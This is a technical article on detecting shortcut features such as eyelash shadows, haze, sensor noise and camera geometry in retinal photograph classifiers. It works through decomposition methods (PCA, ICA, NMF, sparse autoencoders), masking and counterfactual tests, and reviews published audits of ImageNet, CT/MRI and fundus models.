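An attribution map shows where in a photograph a classifier found its evidence, but a highlighted patch over the optic disc could reflect anatomy, colour balance or sharpening. Decomposition instead sorts the evidence by kind. Software splits each photograph, or the numbers a network computes from it, into components, and a person looks at the photographs in which each component is strongest. If a classifier relies on eyelash shadows, one component may be strong in photographs with lashes and weak in those without. An auditor can then measure how much that component adds to the disease score.

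### Pixels, maps or activations

A square colour photograph 224 pixels across is a list of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. Each principal component of such data is also an image, so components computed from pixels suit features that stay in one place. *Application of Principal Component Analysis in Automatic Localization of Optic Disc* used them to find the optic disc and the fovea. They should also suit dust on a lens. A lash shadow would need several components because its position and width vary between patients.

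Sensor noise cannot be a pixel component, because a component is a single picture and two photographs with equally strong grain have different patterns of specks. Adding random noise to every pixel raises the variance of all the components equally without creating a new one.

Researchers can also decompose attribution maps, as SpRAy does by sorting them into clusters. But these maps don't reveal noise or colour casts, so decomposing them doesn't either.

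The third option is to decompose a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. ResNet-50 reduces a photograph to 2,048 of them just before the output. If the classifier uses the strength of the grain, some combination of these numbers must reflect it, even though no pixel component does. Looking at the numbers one at a time is seldom enough, because each can respond to several unrelated things or represent something only in combination with others.

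### What each method assumes

The linear methods all write the activations x of a photograph as a weighted sum:

x ≈ μ + Σₖ zₖvₖ

Here μ is the average over all photographs, vₖ is component k, and zₖ is the strength of that component in this photograph. The methods differ in how they choose the components.

Principal component analysis (PCA) takes v₁ as the direction in which the photographs vary most, v₂ as the direction at right angles to v₁ in which they vary most, and so on. This gives the smallest possible reconstruction error for a given number of components, but a component need not correspond to any one thing. Suppose one activation tracks lash shadow and another tracks haze, each with a variance of 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.5 because both artefacts are more common in older patients. The first principal component is then shadow plus haze, with a variance of 1.5, and the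 second is shadow minus haze, with a variance of 0.5, so neither isolates the lashes.

Independent component analysis (ICA) does not require components to be at right angles to each other. It looks for sources that are statistically independent, which shadow and haze in this example are not. ICA has often worked for separating out blinks, though in recordings of brain activity rather than retinal images. Electrodes on the scalp pick up the voltage of a blink along with the signals from the brain, so the recording is a mixture, x = As, where s holds the sources and each column of A holds how strongly one source reaches each electrode. *Automatic and Direct Identification of Blink Components from Scalp EEG* finds the blink source, sets its column of A to zero and rebuilds the recording without it. *Combining EEG and eye tracking* added recordings of deliberate blinks and eye movements so that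 ICA would separate these sources better. A retinal laboratory could similarly photograph volunteers with their lids half lowered.

Voltages add up, however, whereas a lid blocks light. If an out-of-focus lash lets through 60% of the light, the brightness behind it is 0.6R, where R is the brightness of the bare retina. The logarithm of this is ln R − 0.51, so a linear method could subtract a faint shadow on a logarithmic scale. A closed lid lets through almost nothing, and no method can recover the retina behind it. This is a serious problem for repairing photographs but a smaller one for an audit, which only has to detect the lid.

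Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) leaves out μ and requires the components and their strengths to be non-negative. Components can therefore add to each other but never cancel, so they tend to be recognisable parts of objects. A shadow removes light, so it cannot be a component of a bright photograph unless the software inverts the image first. The activations of many networks are never negative, so they suit NMF better.

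A sparse autoencoder assumes that there are very many possible components but that only a few are present in any one image. It is a small extra network trained on the activations of the network under study. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use this form, here with simpler letters:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

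The matrix E and the offset c turn the activations x into strengths f, which are never negative. The columns of D are the components, which rebuild an approximation x̂ of the original activations, with b as another offset. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λΣₖ fₖ

The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises strength, so most strengths become zero. A larger λ leaves fewer components active. PCA cannot have more components than activations, but a sparse autoencoder usually does, which *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) calls an overcomplete dictionary. A rare artefact can therefore have its own component. However, *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (2025), which used a sparse autoencoder on microscope slides, points out that this training does not guarantee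 components with a single meaning, or one that a person can understand.

Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared several of these methods on the activations of DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model. They fitted each method without labels, then looked for the component that best matched each kind of object in images of everyday scenes. Mean average precision, where 1 is perfect, was 0.224 for the sparse autoencoder, 0.093 for PCA, 0.088 for a relative of NMF and 0.031 for k-means clustering. The number of components does not explain the autoencoder's lead over k-means, since both had 16,384. Even so, the autoencoder's best component reached a precision of 0.3 for only 26% of the kinds of object, so it could easily miss eyelashes.

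### The audit, step by step

An auditor can use any of these methods to look for shortcuts in a finished classifier:

1. Run a large set of photographs through the classifier, record the activations and split them into components.
2. For each component, collect the photographs in which it is strongest.
3. Ask a clinician to name what those photographs have in common, such as a vessel, the disc, a blink, a lash or noise.
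4. Measure how well each component predicts the label, and how much it adds to the classifier's output.
5. Remove the suspicious components and score the classifier again.

The clinician should ideally name the components before seeing any measurements, because knowing that a component strongly predicts disease may make it look like a lesion. An experienced photographer would also help, since many artefacts are easier to recognise for someone who has caused them. People often cannot see noise, so the auditor can instead use a separate program to measure the strength of the grain in each photograph and check which components rise and fall with it.

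Beattie and colleagues measure how well a component predicts the label by taking its highest value in each image and calculating what they call selectivity, 2 × |AUROC − 0.5|. A component that tracked the lash shadow perfectly would have an AUROC of 0.60 in clinic A and 0.40 in clinic B, but a selectivity of 0.20 in both. An auditor comparing clinics should therefore keep the sign of AUROC − 0.5, because a reversal between clinics is the best clue that a component is a shortcut.

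The effect on the output is simple to calculate if the classifier's last step is a weighted sum, S = w·x + b₀. Substituting the linear decomposition gives

S ≈ (w·μ + b₀) + Σₖ zₖ(w·vₖ)

so component k adds zₖ(w·vₖ) to the score. If the lash component has a strength of 2 in some photograph and w·vₖ is 0.55, it adds 1.10 to the log-odds.

A component is a shortcut only if it both predicts the label and adds to the classifier's score. If it predicts the label but adds nothing to the score, the collection is unbalanced but the imbalance does not affect the score. If a lash component adds a lot to the score but does not predict the label, the classifier is probably responding to lashes as if they were lesions.

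Removing a component tests whether the calculation holds. Stevens and colleagues first subtract the autoencoder's reconstruction x̂ from the original activations x to get the error, e = x − x̂. They then change the strength of one component, rebuild the activations, add e back and compare the new output with the old one. If they did not add e back, the output could change merely because the autoencoder is inaccurate. However, e may contain some of the artefact, which then remains after the removal.

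In clinic A, removing a perfect lash component would lower the score of a borderline patient with a shadow from 56% to 30%. The classifier should then do slightly worse on clinic A's test photographs and better on clinic B's. If it did worse on both, the component probably contained some real evidence of disease.

### Bird feeders in ImageNet

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) used a version of PCA to carry out an audit of this kind on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 categories. For each category, they multiplied each of the 2,048 final activations of a ResNet-50 by its weight for that category, then found the principal components of the results across the category's training images. The score for the category equals the sum of the components' contributions plus a constant.

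Neuhaus and colleagues could not inspect all 2,048 components for each of 1,000 categories, so they took the 128 with the most variance in each category. For each component, they started with a plain grey image and changed its pixels to make the component as strong as possible. They then kept the ten components whose images the network most confidently assigned to the category. The method works only for a network trained to resist small malicious changes to its input, because images generated from an ordinary network look like noise.

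A machine learning researcher then looked at each component's generated picture, the five training images in which it was strongest and their Grad-CAM maps, and marked the component if all of these mainly showed something other than the object. This took about 45 seconds per category and about 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 harmful components remained, in 233 categories.

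One misleading feature was a bird feeder. Feeders were visible in 15% of the training images of hummingbirds, and the network classified pictures of feeders without birds as "hummingbird", even when there were bees on the feeder and "bee" was one of the categories. Neuhaus and colleagues confirmed such findings with real photographs. For each of 100 components, they collected 75 images that contained the misleading feature but not the object. Other networks made the same mistakes, which suggests that the training images were the cause.

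They also removed each harmful component's positive contribution to the score, without retraining the network. The AUROC for separating real examples of a category from the misleading images rose from 0.630 to 0.763 on average, while ordinary accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. The AUROC rose much less for stronger networks, for example from 0.803 to 0.819 for ConvNeXt-L.

A retinal shortcut would be harder to catch. Neuhaus and colleagues called a feature harmful only if it could make the classifier predict a category when the object was absent. For example, a lash shadow might raise a patient's predicted chance of disease from 5%, based on the retina alone, to 14%. That is far too low for a referral, so the shadow would not count as harmful, even though it would lead to the referral of a borderline patient.

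Their repair would also be incomplete in clinic A. A shadow raises the log-odds there by 1.10 + 0.25 = 1.35. The method measures contributions relative to the category average, and 30% of the diseased photographs have a shadow, so its presence contributes +0.945 and its absence −0.405. Removing only the positive part would leave a gap of 0.405 between photographs with and without a shadow, which is 30% of the original effect. For a lash component, removing both parts would be better.

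### Sparse autoencoders on CT and MRI scans

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on activations from 909,873 slices of 1,844 CT and MRI scans from ten institutions. The activations came from two pretrained models, DINOv3 and a medical one called BiomedParse, and from a copy of BiomedParse with random weights, used as a control.

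The best autoencoder for BiomedParse reproduced 94.1% of the variance in the activations, and the best for DINOv3 reproduced 84.1%. These high figures are weak evidence that the components are meaningful, because autoencoders for the random copy reproduced up to 91.5% even though their components recognised anatomy poorly, with AUROCs between 0.606 and 0.651. The full activations of the two trained models had AUROCs of 0.907 and 0.912.

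With only ten components, BiomedParse kept 87.8% of its AUROC and DINOv3 kept 82.4%. These percentages overstate how much performance was kept, because guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. Even the random copy's components would have kept 67% to 72% by the same measure. The implied AUROC is about 0.80 for BiomedParse, which is 73% of its original advantage over guessing, and about 0.75 for DINOv3, which is 61%. Ten components still carry a lot of information, but they miss much of what the full activations contain.

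MedGemma, a language model that can read images, then described 100 components from each model. A separate run of MedGemma saw the same images with five descriptions and chose the right one for 83 of the DINOv3 components and 70 of the BiomedParse components, when guessing would have given 20. The descriptions covered the type of scan, the viewing plane, anatomy and patient characteristics. No clinician checked them, and the collection has no images of the retina.

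Wesp and colleagues chose the 100 components in a way that would probably have missed most artefacts. They ranked components by whether the ten strongest images for each showed the same few organs. A component for scanner noise could appear in images of any organ, so it would score badly however clearly it represented noise. A retinal audit should instead rank components by how well they predict the label and how much they add to the output.

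Sparse autoencoders can find artefacts in other kinds of image. *The Deepfake Detective* (2025) studies a network that recognises faked faces and reports that some components clearly corresponded to known types of artefact. It leaves naming most of the components to later work.

### The missing retinal audit

No retinal study seems to have isolated a component for blinks, eyelashes or sensor noise. The closest is *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), in which Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues audited three classifiers for retinal photographs, three for photographs of the outside of the eye and two for chest X-rays. For each classifier, they trained an image generator to redraw the images while preserving the classifier's output. The generator has 5,952 internal controls, which serve as the components. Raising or lowering one redraws the image with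 a single property changed, such as the width of the veins.

Lang and colleagues discarded the first 2,048 controls, which tended to make coarse and unrealistic changes. They moved each remaining control up and down by four standard deviations in 1,000 images and counted how often the classifier's prediction changed by more than 0.15. About ten controls per classifier passed their thresholds. A panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists then discussed what a selection of these controls represented.

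A classifier for low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia, used photographs of the outside of the eye and had an AUROC of 0.79. Thicker, denser eyeliner in the redrawn photograph raised both its prediction of low haemoglobin and the network's prediction that the patient was female. Anaemia is common among women of reproductive age, so the panel suspected that the classifier was using make-up as a clue to the patient's sex. This is good evidence that something at the lid margin can become a shortcut, but the generator may have changed more than the eyeliner, and Lang and colleagues did not check the result with real photographs of people with and without make-up.

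They found a similar effect in chest X-rays, where a darker image raised the prediction of disease. The panel attributed this to hospitals often X-raying the sickest patients in bed with portable machines, whose exposure varies more. Darkness could similarly become linked with disease in retinal photographs.

Lang and colleagues describe only anatomical components for retinal photographs. Wider veins raised the prediction that a person smoked, and narrower arteries raised the prediction of high blood pressure. In the sex classifier, more visible vessels in the choroid, the layer behind the retina, raised the prediction of "male". Earlier research had suggested the opposite, and the panel thought differences in short-sightedness or pigment between the men and women in the collection might explain the result. Brightness and focus also affect how clearly these vessels appear, so this component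 could be partly an artefact, but nobody has tested this.

These results are only weak evidence that the retinal classifiers ignored artefacts. Lang and colleagues filtered the UK Biobank photographs for quality before training, which would have removed many that showed lids or shadows. They also discarded controls that made coarse changes, some of which may have affected lids or overall darkness. One expert in each field then chose which components the panel would discuss, partly by whether the change looked physiologically plausible, and a lash shadow might well fail that test.

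In *Exploring the Latent Structure of AMD Severity Using Retinal Foundation Models*, Fineschi, Panic and colleagues (2026) kept poor-quality photographs in their data but looked only for signs of disease. They studied RET-CLIP, a retinal foundation model, with 3,931 pairs of photographs from a long-running study of age-related macular degeneration, which damages the centre of the retina. They trained classifiers on RET-CLIP's activations, picked out the most influential ones and tested these against signs such as drusen, the deposits typical of the disease. They also looked at the photographs in which each of these activations was strongest.

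The influential activations correlated with signs of the disease, but an activation that tracked haze might too. Macular degeneration and cataract, which makes photographs hazy, both become more common with age, so haze could be more common in the worse grades. Fineschi and colleagues acknowledge that the photographs may contain artefacts, but they had no labels for haze, lashes or noise to compare with the activations.

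*Population Structure Analysis of an Inbred Population using Quantitative Shape Phenotyping* (2026) used components only to describe the shape of the optic nerve head. It used them to tell two populations apart, with an AUROC of 0.59 for components from a layered autoencoder and 0.53 for PCA. *Eye Image-based Algorithms to Estimate Percentage Closure of Eye and Saccadic Ratio* (2023), a study of alertness, does use components to represent the eyelids, but they come from images of the outside of the eye. Its software has separate sets of principal components for open, partly closed and closed eyes, and assigns a new image to the set that reconstructs it best.

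### Why two audits can disagree

Even a careful retinal audit might not give the same components twice. Let V be a matrix whose columns are the components and z a list of their strengths. For any rotation R,

Vz = (VR)(Rᵀz)

so the rotated components VR rebuild the activations exactly as well as V does. Each method uses its own assumption to choose among the possible rotations. PCA has no way to choose if two components have the same variance, and ICA has none if two or more of the sources follow a bell curve.

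Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Paulo and Belrose (2025, cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, 2026) reported that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. An auditor could train several autoencoders from different random starts and trust only the components that recur. But if a lash component appeared in only one of five runs, its absence from the other four would not show that the classifier ignored lashes.

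The penalty on strength can also merge an artefact with anatomy. Suppose a lash shadow always falls across the same lower vessels, and the network represents shadow and vessels by two directions at right angles. Two separate components of length 1, each with a strength of 1, incur a total penalty of 2λ. One combined component of length 1 rebuilds the same activations with a strength of √2, so its penalty is only about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the combined component. A clinician who looked at the photographs in which it is strongest might reasonably name it "lower vessels", but removing it would remove real evidence along with the shadow.

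A single artefact can also be split across components. *Removing ocular artifacts from magnetoencephalographic data on naturalistic reading of continuous texts* used ICA on magnetic recordings of the brain and found one person's blinks split between a strong component and a weaker one that was hard to recognise. If eyelid artefacts were split this way in a retinal classifier, removing only the obvious component would make the classifier look less dependent on lids than it was.

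### Separating the camera with labels

Researchers can use labels to determine what each component represents. They can reserve part of the representation for the camera and train the network to put the camera information there, instead of searching for a camera component after training. Müller and colleagues did this with 75,989 EyePACS photographs of 24,336 people, using 60% of the collection for training. The same idea can also be used to train a safer classifier.

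Their first model is an encoder, a network that turns each photograph into 16 numbers. Four form a subspace for age and twelve a subspace for the camera. A second version has eight numbers for ethnicity and twelve for the camera. Each subspace has its own small classifier, so training makes it encode its own attribute, but nothing yet stops it from encoding the other attribute too.

Müller and colleagues measured the leakage by trying to predict each factor from each subspace. They gave each photograph the most common label among the 30 photographs with the most similar numbers in that subspace. This identified the camera from the age subspace with an accuracy 28% above chance, compared with 45% from the camera's own subspace. The ethnicity subspace leaked more and mostly encoded the camera, which was identified from it with an accuracy 44% above chance, compared with 47% from the camera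 subspace. Accuracy for ethnicity was only 8% to 9% above chance in either subspace, partly because 71% of the patients were Latin American, which left little room for improvement.

Müller and colleagues then added a penalty on the distance correlation between the subspaces. Ordinary correlation measures only straight-line relationships, whereas distance correlation detects any kind of dependence. To calculate it for n photographs, take the distance aᵢⱼ between photographs i and j in the first subspace, and centre it:

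Aᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ − (mean of row i) − (mean of column j) + (mean of all distances)

Do the same in the second subspace to get Bᵢⱼ. The distance covariance and distance correlation are then

dCov²(u, v) = (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ

dCor(u, v) = dCov(u, v) / √(dCov(u, u) dCov(v, v))

The result lies between 0 and 1. It is high when photographs close together in one subspace are also close together in the other. With unlimited data, it is 0 only if the two subspaces are independent.

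For example, three photographs might have exposures of −1 (too dark), 0 (correct) and 1 (too bright), and a second number that is 1 if the exposure is wrong and 0 if it is right. The exposure completely determines the second number. Their ordinary correlation is still 0, because the second number is 1 at both extremes, but their distance correlation is 0.56.

Training minimises the classification error plus a penalty equal to λ times the distance correlation. The penalty made it harder to read a factor from the wrong subspace, while each factor remained readable from its own. Müller and colleagues used a λ of 0.5, but at 2 or more the age subspace lost most of its information about age. They also needed large batches of photographs, because the estimate of distance correlation is unreliable in small ones. Batches of 512 worked, while batches of 8 and 64 left too much camera information in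 the age subspace.

Their second model can also generate images, and it has a third subspace of 16 numbers for everything else about the patient's eye, which they call identity. This model separated the factors fairly well even without the penalty. In the version for ethnicity, the penalty lowered camera prediction performance by a further 7% in the ethnicity subspace and 5% in the identity subspace.

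The generator turns the numbers back into a photograph, so Müller and colleagues could swap one subspace between two people and see what changed. They tested the age subspace with a separate classifier that sorted the redrawn photographs into three age groups. Without a swap, its accuracy was 70%. After a swap, it was 66% when they counted the other person's age group as correct and 40% when they counted the original person's, close to the 37% expected by chance. The age subspace therefore controls most of what this classifier uses to judge age.

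Swapping the camera subspace usually made subtle changes, but it sometimes altered the optic disc or the vessels. A change of camera cannot do that, so the camera subspace must still contain some anatomy. Photographs of Indian patients and photographs from one Canon model also still clustered together in the ethnicity subspace, even with the penalty.

Some of this mixing is unavoidable when the factors are correlated in the data. For two yes-or-no properties, distance correlation equals the absolute value of the phi coefficient, which is 0.25 for disease and lash shadow in clinic A. If one subspace encoded the diagnosis perfectly and another encoded the shadow perfectly, their distance correlation would be 0.25. The penalty could fall further only if one of them became less accurate. More balanced data would solve this better than a stronger penalty.

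The model also separates only labelled factors. Müller and colleagues masked the top and bottom of their good-quality photographs, so few lids or lashes can have remained. If they had kept the lashes without labelling them, the generator would still have needed to store them somewhere to redraw them, most likely in the identity subspace along with the vessels. The camera labels give only the make and model, so two cameras of the same model share a label even if their sharpening settings differ or one has dust on its lens.

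## Testing whether a classifier depends on an artefact

A warm band on an attribution map, a component that is strong in photographs with lashes, or a correlation between shadows and scores can suggest that a classifier uses eyelash shadows, but none of these proves it. Shadowed photographs in clinic A more often show disease, so even a classifier that used only the retina would tend to give them higher scores. To find out whether the shadow itself matters, a researcher has to change only the shadow and see whether the score changes. Some interventions remove a component from the network's activations, but most alter the photograph.

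The researcher can test the existing network on the altered photographs or train a new network on them. Testing the existing network shows what it uses, but the network may fail simply because the altered photographs are unlike its training data. Training a new network avoids this problem, but its success shows only that the altered photographs contain useful information, which the original network may never have used.

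### Adding or hiding the artefact

To test for lashes, software can darken a lash-shaped band in n clean photographs. If xᵢ is a photograph, x′ᵢ the version with the band and S the score in log-odds, the average change is

Δ = (1/n) Σᵢ [S(x′ᵢ) − S(xᵢ)]

A network that had learned the shadow perfectly in clinic A would have a Δ of 1.35, the full difference in log-odds between photographs with and without a shadow. Age, diagnosis and camera cannot explain the change, because they are the same in both versions of each photograph. The test can also be small, because a hundred photographs give a standard error of 0.1 if the changes in individual photographs have a standard deviation of 1.

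Pasting a dark band of lashes onto a photograph works best as a test when the eye is healthy, because a band over a lesion would also hide real evidence. A useful control is to spread the same amount of darkening over the whole frame. If the score rises as much as it did with the band, the network probably responds to darkness in general and not to lashes.

Δ would also be positive if the network mistook lashes for bleeding. To distinguish this from a shortcut, the researcher could train the same kind of network on clinic B's photographs, where lashes are more common in images of healthy eyes. If Δ becomes negative, the effect of lashes depends on which label they accompany in the training data, as expected of a shortcut. If Δ stays positive, resemblance to bleeding is the better explanation.

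Grain is easy to add because the variances of independent noise add up. The software can raise the grain from a standard deviation of 4 grey levels to 5 by adding independent noise with a standard deviation of √(5² − 4²) = 3. It should add this noise before shrinking and compressing the photograph, since both steps change the grain. Removing grain is harder because smoothing can also erase microaneurysms.

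Hiding an artefact can leave the shortcut in place. If software covered every shadow in clinic A with a black patch, a network trained on the patched photographs could use the patches as it would have used the shadows. The remedy is to add similar patches to photographs without shadows until patches are equally common in both groups. The black masks that Xiao and colleagues put over lids could have left this kind of clue.

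### Hiding the retina

Researchers can also hide the part of the image that should show the disease. If a classifier still works, it must be using something else, though that could be a real sign of disease elsewhere in the image. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, tried this on chest X-rays and on photographs of eyes with and without glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. They hid the lungs or the optic disc, or kept only that region and hid everything else. In each case, the boundary was either the region's exact outline or a rectangular box around it. They trained five networks on each version of the images and averaged the results.

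The X-ray results strongly suggest that the networks used shortcuts. Networks trained and tested with the whole box around the lungs hidden had an AUROC of at least 0.74 for all five conditions studied. For pneumonia, a simple model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray scored 0.60, so those three facts alone do not explain the result. A radiology resident found only 2 of 35 cases in images with the lungs hidden.

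The 2024 preprint of *Mask of Truth* gives more figures for effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Networks trained on full X-rays had an AUROC of 0.86 when the lungs were hidden and 0.47 when only the lungs remained. The masks could produce this gap even if the networks relied on the fluid. The fluid collects between the lung and the chest wall, so a mask that follows the lung's outline can leave it visible. The lungs-only image removes the fluid and turns the surroundings black, which did not occur in the training images. When the whole box around the lungs remained, the AUROC was 0.91.

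For glaucoma, Sourget and colleagues trained networks on Chákṣu, a collection of 1,345 photographs from three cameras. They also tested the networks on 18,000 photographs from AIROGS, a public glaucoma challenge.

| Training photographs | AUROC on Chákṣu, same masking | AUROC on AIROGS, full photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Only the disc, exact outline | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Only the disc, box | 0.64 | 0.52 |
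| Disc hidden, exact outline | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Disc hidden, box | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The results with the disc hidden are evidence against a strong camera shortcut in Chákṣu. One of its cameras prints text beside the retina and another crops the edges, and the networks' attribution maps highlighted these borders. But the networks did little better than chance when the disc was hidden and the borders were left visible. The full-photograph networks also scored almost as well on AIROGS as on Chákṣu, which would be surprising if they relied heavily on marks left by Chákṣu's cameras.

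The other AIROGS results are harder to interpret because the networks were trained on masked photographs but tested on full ones. Their failure therefore doesn't show that the disc is uninformative in AIROGS.

Sourget and colleagues suspect a different shortcut in Chákṣu, disc size. Doctors look for glaucoma by comparing the disc with the cup, the hollow at its centre, and disc size alone is not a sign of the disease. When they enlarged the visible patch only in photographs of eyes with glaucoma, the smallest enlargement raised the AUROC of the disc-only networks to 1.0. The networks apparently treated a larger patch as a sign of glaucoma.

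However, enlarging the patch also exposes a ring of retina around the disc, which was absent from these networks' training images and may have affected their output. A network trained on full photographs has no patch to measure, so it may not use disc size at all. The mask's outline may also carry information beyond the disc's width and height, since the AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64 when a box with the same dimensions replaced it. The same five experts diagnosed glaucoma and outlined the discs, so their diagnosis could have influenced how they drew the outline, but nobody has tested this.

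A better result with the disc hidden would not have proved a shortcut either. Glaucoma destroys nerve fibres that run across the retina, and their loss can be visible well away from the disc. Sourget and colleagues cite a study by Hemelings and colleagues in which networks detected glaucoma well without the disc. Those networks could have used signs of nerve fibre loss, camera effects or both.

Sourget and colleagues also compared the full-photograph network's activations before and after masking. Hiding the disc barely changed them (a cosine similarity of 0.97, where 1 means the same direction), while hiding everything else changed them more (0.69). Similar activations are a poor substitute for a test of the output, though. A photograph without its disc still shares most of its pixels with the original, so it could produce similar activations even if the disc affected the classification.

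Masking studies need a control that hides a region of the same size and shape elsewhere in the photograph, which the erasing experiment in the Seoul autism study lacked. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Multi-Task Retinal Imaging Reveals Microvascular Signals for Systemic Risk Stratification*, tested a network that predicts kidney problems in people with diabetes. Hiding the vessels lowered its AUROC from 0.665 to 0.610, and hiding the macula or the background had a smaller effect. They conclude that vessels are the main source of information, but they also lacked this control. A vessel mask puts thin, branching marks all over the photograph, and the same marks shifted off the vessels might have lowered the AUROC as much. The 0.665 is also uncertain, because the highest AUROC in the paper's table of results for kidney problems is 0.629.

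Disease sometimes affects the same region that a researcher would mask. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* reports that its classifier was less accurate in eyes with disease at the fovea, and takes this as a sign that the fovea matters. The odds of a correct answer were about a third of those in healthy eyes (odds ratio 0.36, 95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.70). However, patients with foveal disease may also be older, have cloudier lenses or struggle to look at the camera's target, so this comparison is weaker evidence than deliberately changing the same photograph.

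### Training on the artefact alone

A researcher can also train a classifier on the suspected artefacts alone, such as scores for blur, darkness and lash coverage, or the pixels outside the round field. Those pixels contain no retina, so if they predict the diagnosis in new patients from the same collection, the clue must come from the camera, the software or how someone prepared the files. The three-fact model for chest X-rays is the same kind of test.

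Quality scores are more ambiguous, because haze can also come from disease. They can still show how much of a classifier's performance a shortcut could explain. If quality scores alone have an AUROC of 0.60 and the full classifier has 0.95, most of the classifier's performance must come from something else. The classifier could still use quality to decide borderline cases, and only an intervention on the classifier would reveal this.

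### RETFound and the look of the background

In August 2026, *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features* reported the clearest evidence so far that a photograph's geometry can act as a shortcut for retinal image classifiers. It used 381 good-quality photographs from the public FIVES collection: 168 of healthy eyes, 83 of eyes with glaucoma and 130 of eyes with diabetic retinopathy. The classifier was a small model that used RETFound's activations without retraining RETFound.

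The round field was slightly larger in the healthy photographs. Its radius was mostly 990 to 996 pixels, compared with about 975 to 985 in the other two groups. Shrinking the photographs from 2,048 pixels across to 224 reduces this difference to only about a pixel and a half. When the researchers cropped all the photographs to the area they had in common, RETFound's accuracy fell from 0.927 to 0.806, or about 46 fewer correct answers. Three networks pretrained on everyday photographs each lost 6 to 7 percentage points.

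Cropping the radius from 993 pixels to 975 also removes some retina, but this is less than 4% of the area, so signs of disease in the removed rim are unlikely to explain the whole fall. The optic disc was in a similar position in all three groups, which also points to the camera or the preparation of the files rather than anatomy. The test does not show whether the classifier used the size of the field, its position or the appearance of its edge.

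The researchers next altered the background of the cropped photographs, while keeping the optic disc, the vessels and the area next to the vessels.

| Change to the background | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.806 |
| Colour standardised | 0.725 |
| Contrast reduced | 0.763 |
| Brightness standardised | 0.760 |
| All three together | 0.682 |
| Detected lesions painted out | 0.803 |

Painting out the lesions reduced the number of correct answers by only one overall, while standardising colour reduced it by about 31. These results don't establish that RETFound ignores lesions and diagnoses disease from the colour of the photograph. The software that found the lesions may have missed some, especially the smallest, and painting over them can leave traces. The background's colour and contrast can also show disease. Bleeding is dark red, exudates are pale yellow and the loss of nerve fibres changes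 the retina's sheen, so standardising colour removes signs of disease along with camera effects.

If the small model was trained on altered photographs, the fall in accuracy measures lost information, but if it was trained on unaltered ones, part of the fall may occur because the altered photographs look different from its training data. A narrower test would shift only the average colour of each photograph and preserve the differences between neighbouring areas. Lesions would stay visible, so a large fall would be clearer evidence that the model relies on colour from the camera or natural pigment.

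### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image is a photograph altered so that the classifier's answer changes. Software searches for the alteration, so the researcher doesn't have to choose an artefact in advance. If a classifier relied on lashes, the software might change its answer from "healthy" to "diseased" by adding a lash shadow.

Boreiko, Ilanchezian and colleagues, in *Visual explanations for the detection of diabetic retinopathy from retinal fundus images*, a study from the University of Tübingen, start with a photograph x₀ and a desired diagnosis k. The software looks for

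x̃ = argmax log p(k | x), subject to ‖x − x₀‖ₚ ≤ ε

The software generates the image that the classifier most confidently assigns to class k, among those within a distance ε of the original. It can change only the round field, so a shortcut in the border would not appear in the generated image.

The choice of p also affects which shortcuts can appear. For a small change, the best alteration to pixel i is proportional to |gᵢ|^(1/(p−1)), where gᵢ is the gradient of log p(k | x) at that pixel. If a lesion pixel has ten times the gradient of a lash pixel, the software changes it 100 times as much with p = 1.5, ten times as much with p = 2 and about twice as much with p = 4. Boreiko and colleagues tried all three and preferred 1.5 because its changes best matched lesions that experts had marked. Of the three values, however, 1.5 is the least likely to reveal a wide, faint lash shadow.

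Counterfactuals from an ordinary network are hard to interpret, like the generated pictures in the ImageNet audit. Boreiko and colleagues therefore averaged the ordinary network's probabilities with those of a network trained to resist small malicious changes to images. The combination was about as accurate (89.7%) as the ordinary network (89.5%), while the resistant network alone was only 78.4% accurate. Training a network to resist such changes may make it less sensitive to fine grain, in which case the combination's counterfactuals would understate how much an ordinary network depends on noise.

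The counterfactuals mostly changed lesions. The software strengthened or added lesions to make an eye look diseased, and smoothed them out or covered them with invented vessels to make it look healthy. In one photograph it left an artefact near the optic nerve unchanged, which Boreiko and colleagues take as a sign that the classifier had correctly learned to disregard it. That conclusion is too strong, because the software could reach high confidence by changing the lesions alone. Removing the artefact and measuring the classifier's score would have been a better test.

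The Tübingen group later made more realistic counterfactuals with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image in many small steps. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, add noise to the original photograph but stop halfway to keep some of its structure. As the model removes the noise, the classifier's gradients steer it towards the chosen diagnosis and a penalty keeps the result close to the original. An example counterfactual in an earlier version of the work, *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023), made existing lesions more prominent and added new ones. Ophthalmologists and AI researchers could not tell the fundus counterfactuals from real photographs.

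Boreiko and colleagues had warned that an image generator's learned bias towards normal-looking pictures could hide a classifier's reliance on shortcuts, and the same applies to a diffusion model. Ilanchezian and colleagues trained their diffusion model on 46,921 EyePACS photographs rated good or excellent, plus 2,631 from two other collections that they did not check for quality, so it would probably seldom generate eyelashes. The classifiers were also trained on the good and excellent EyePACS photographs, so they had few examples of eyelashes to learn from.

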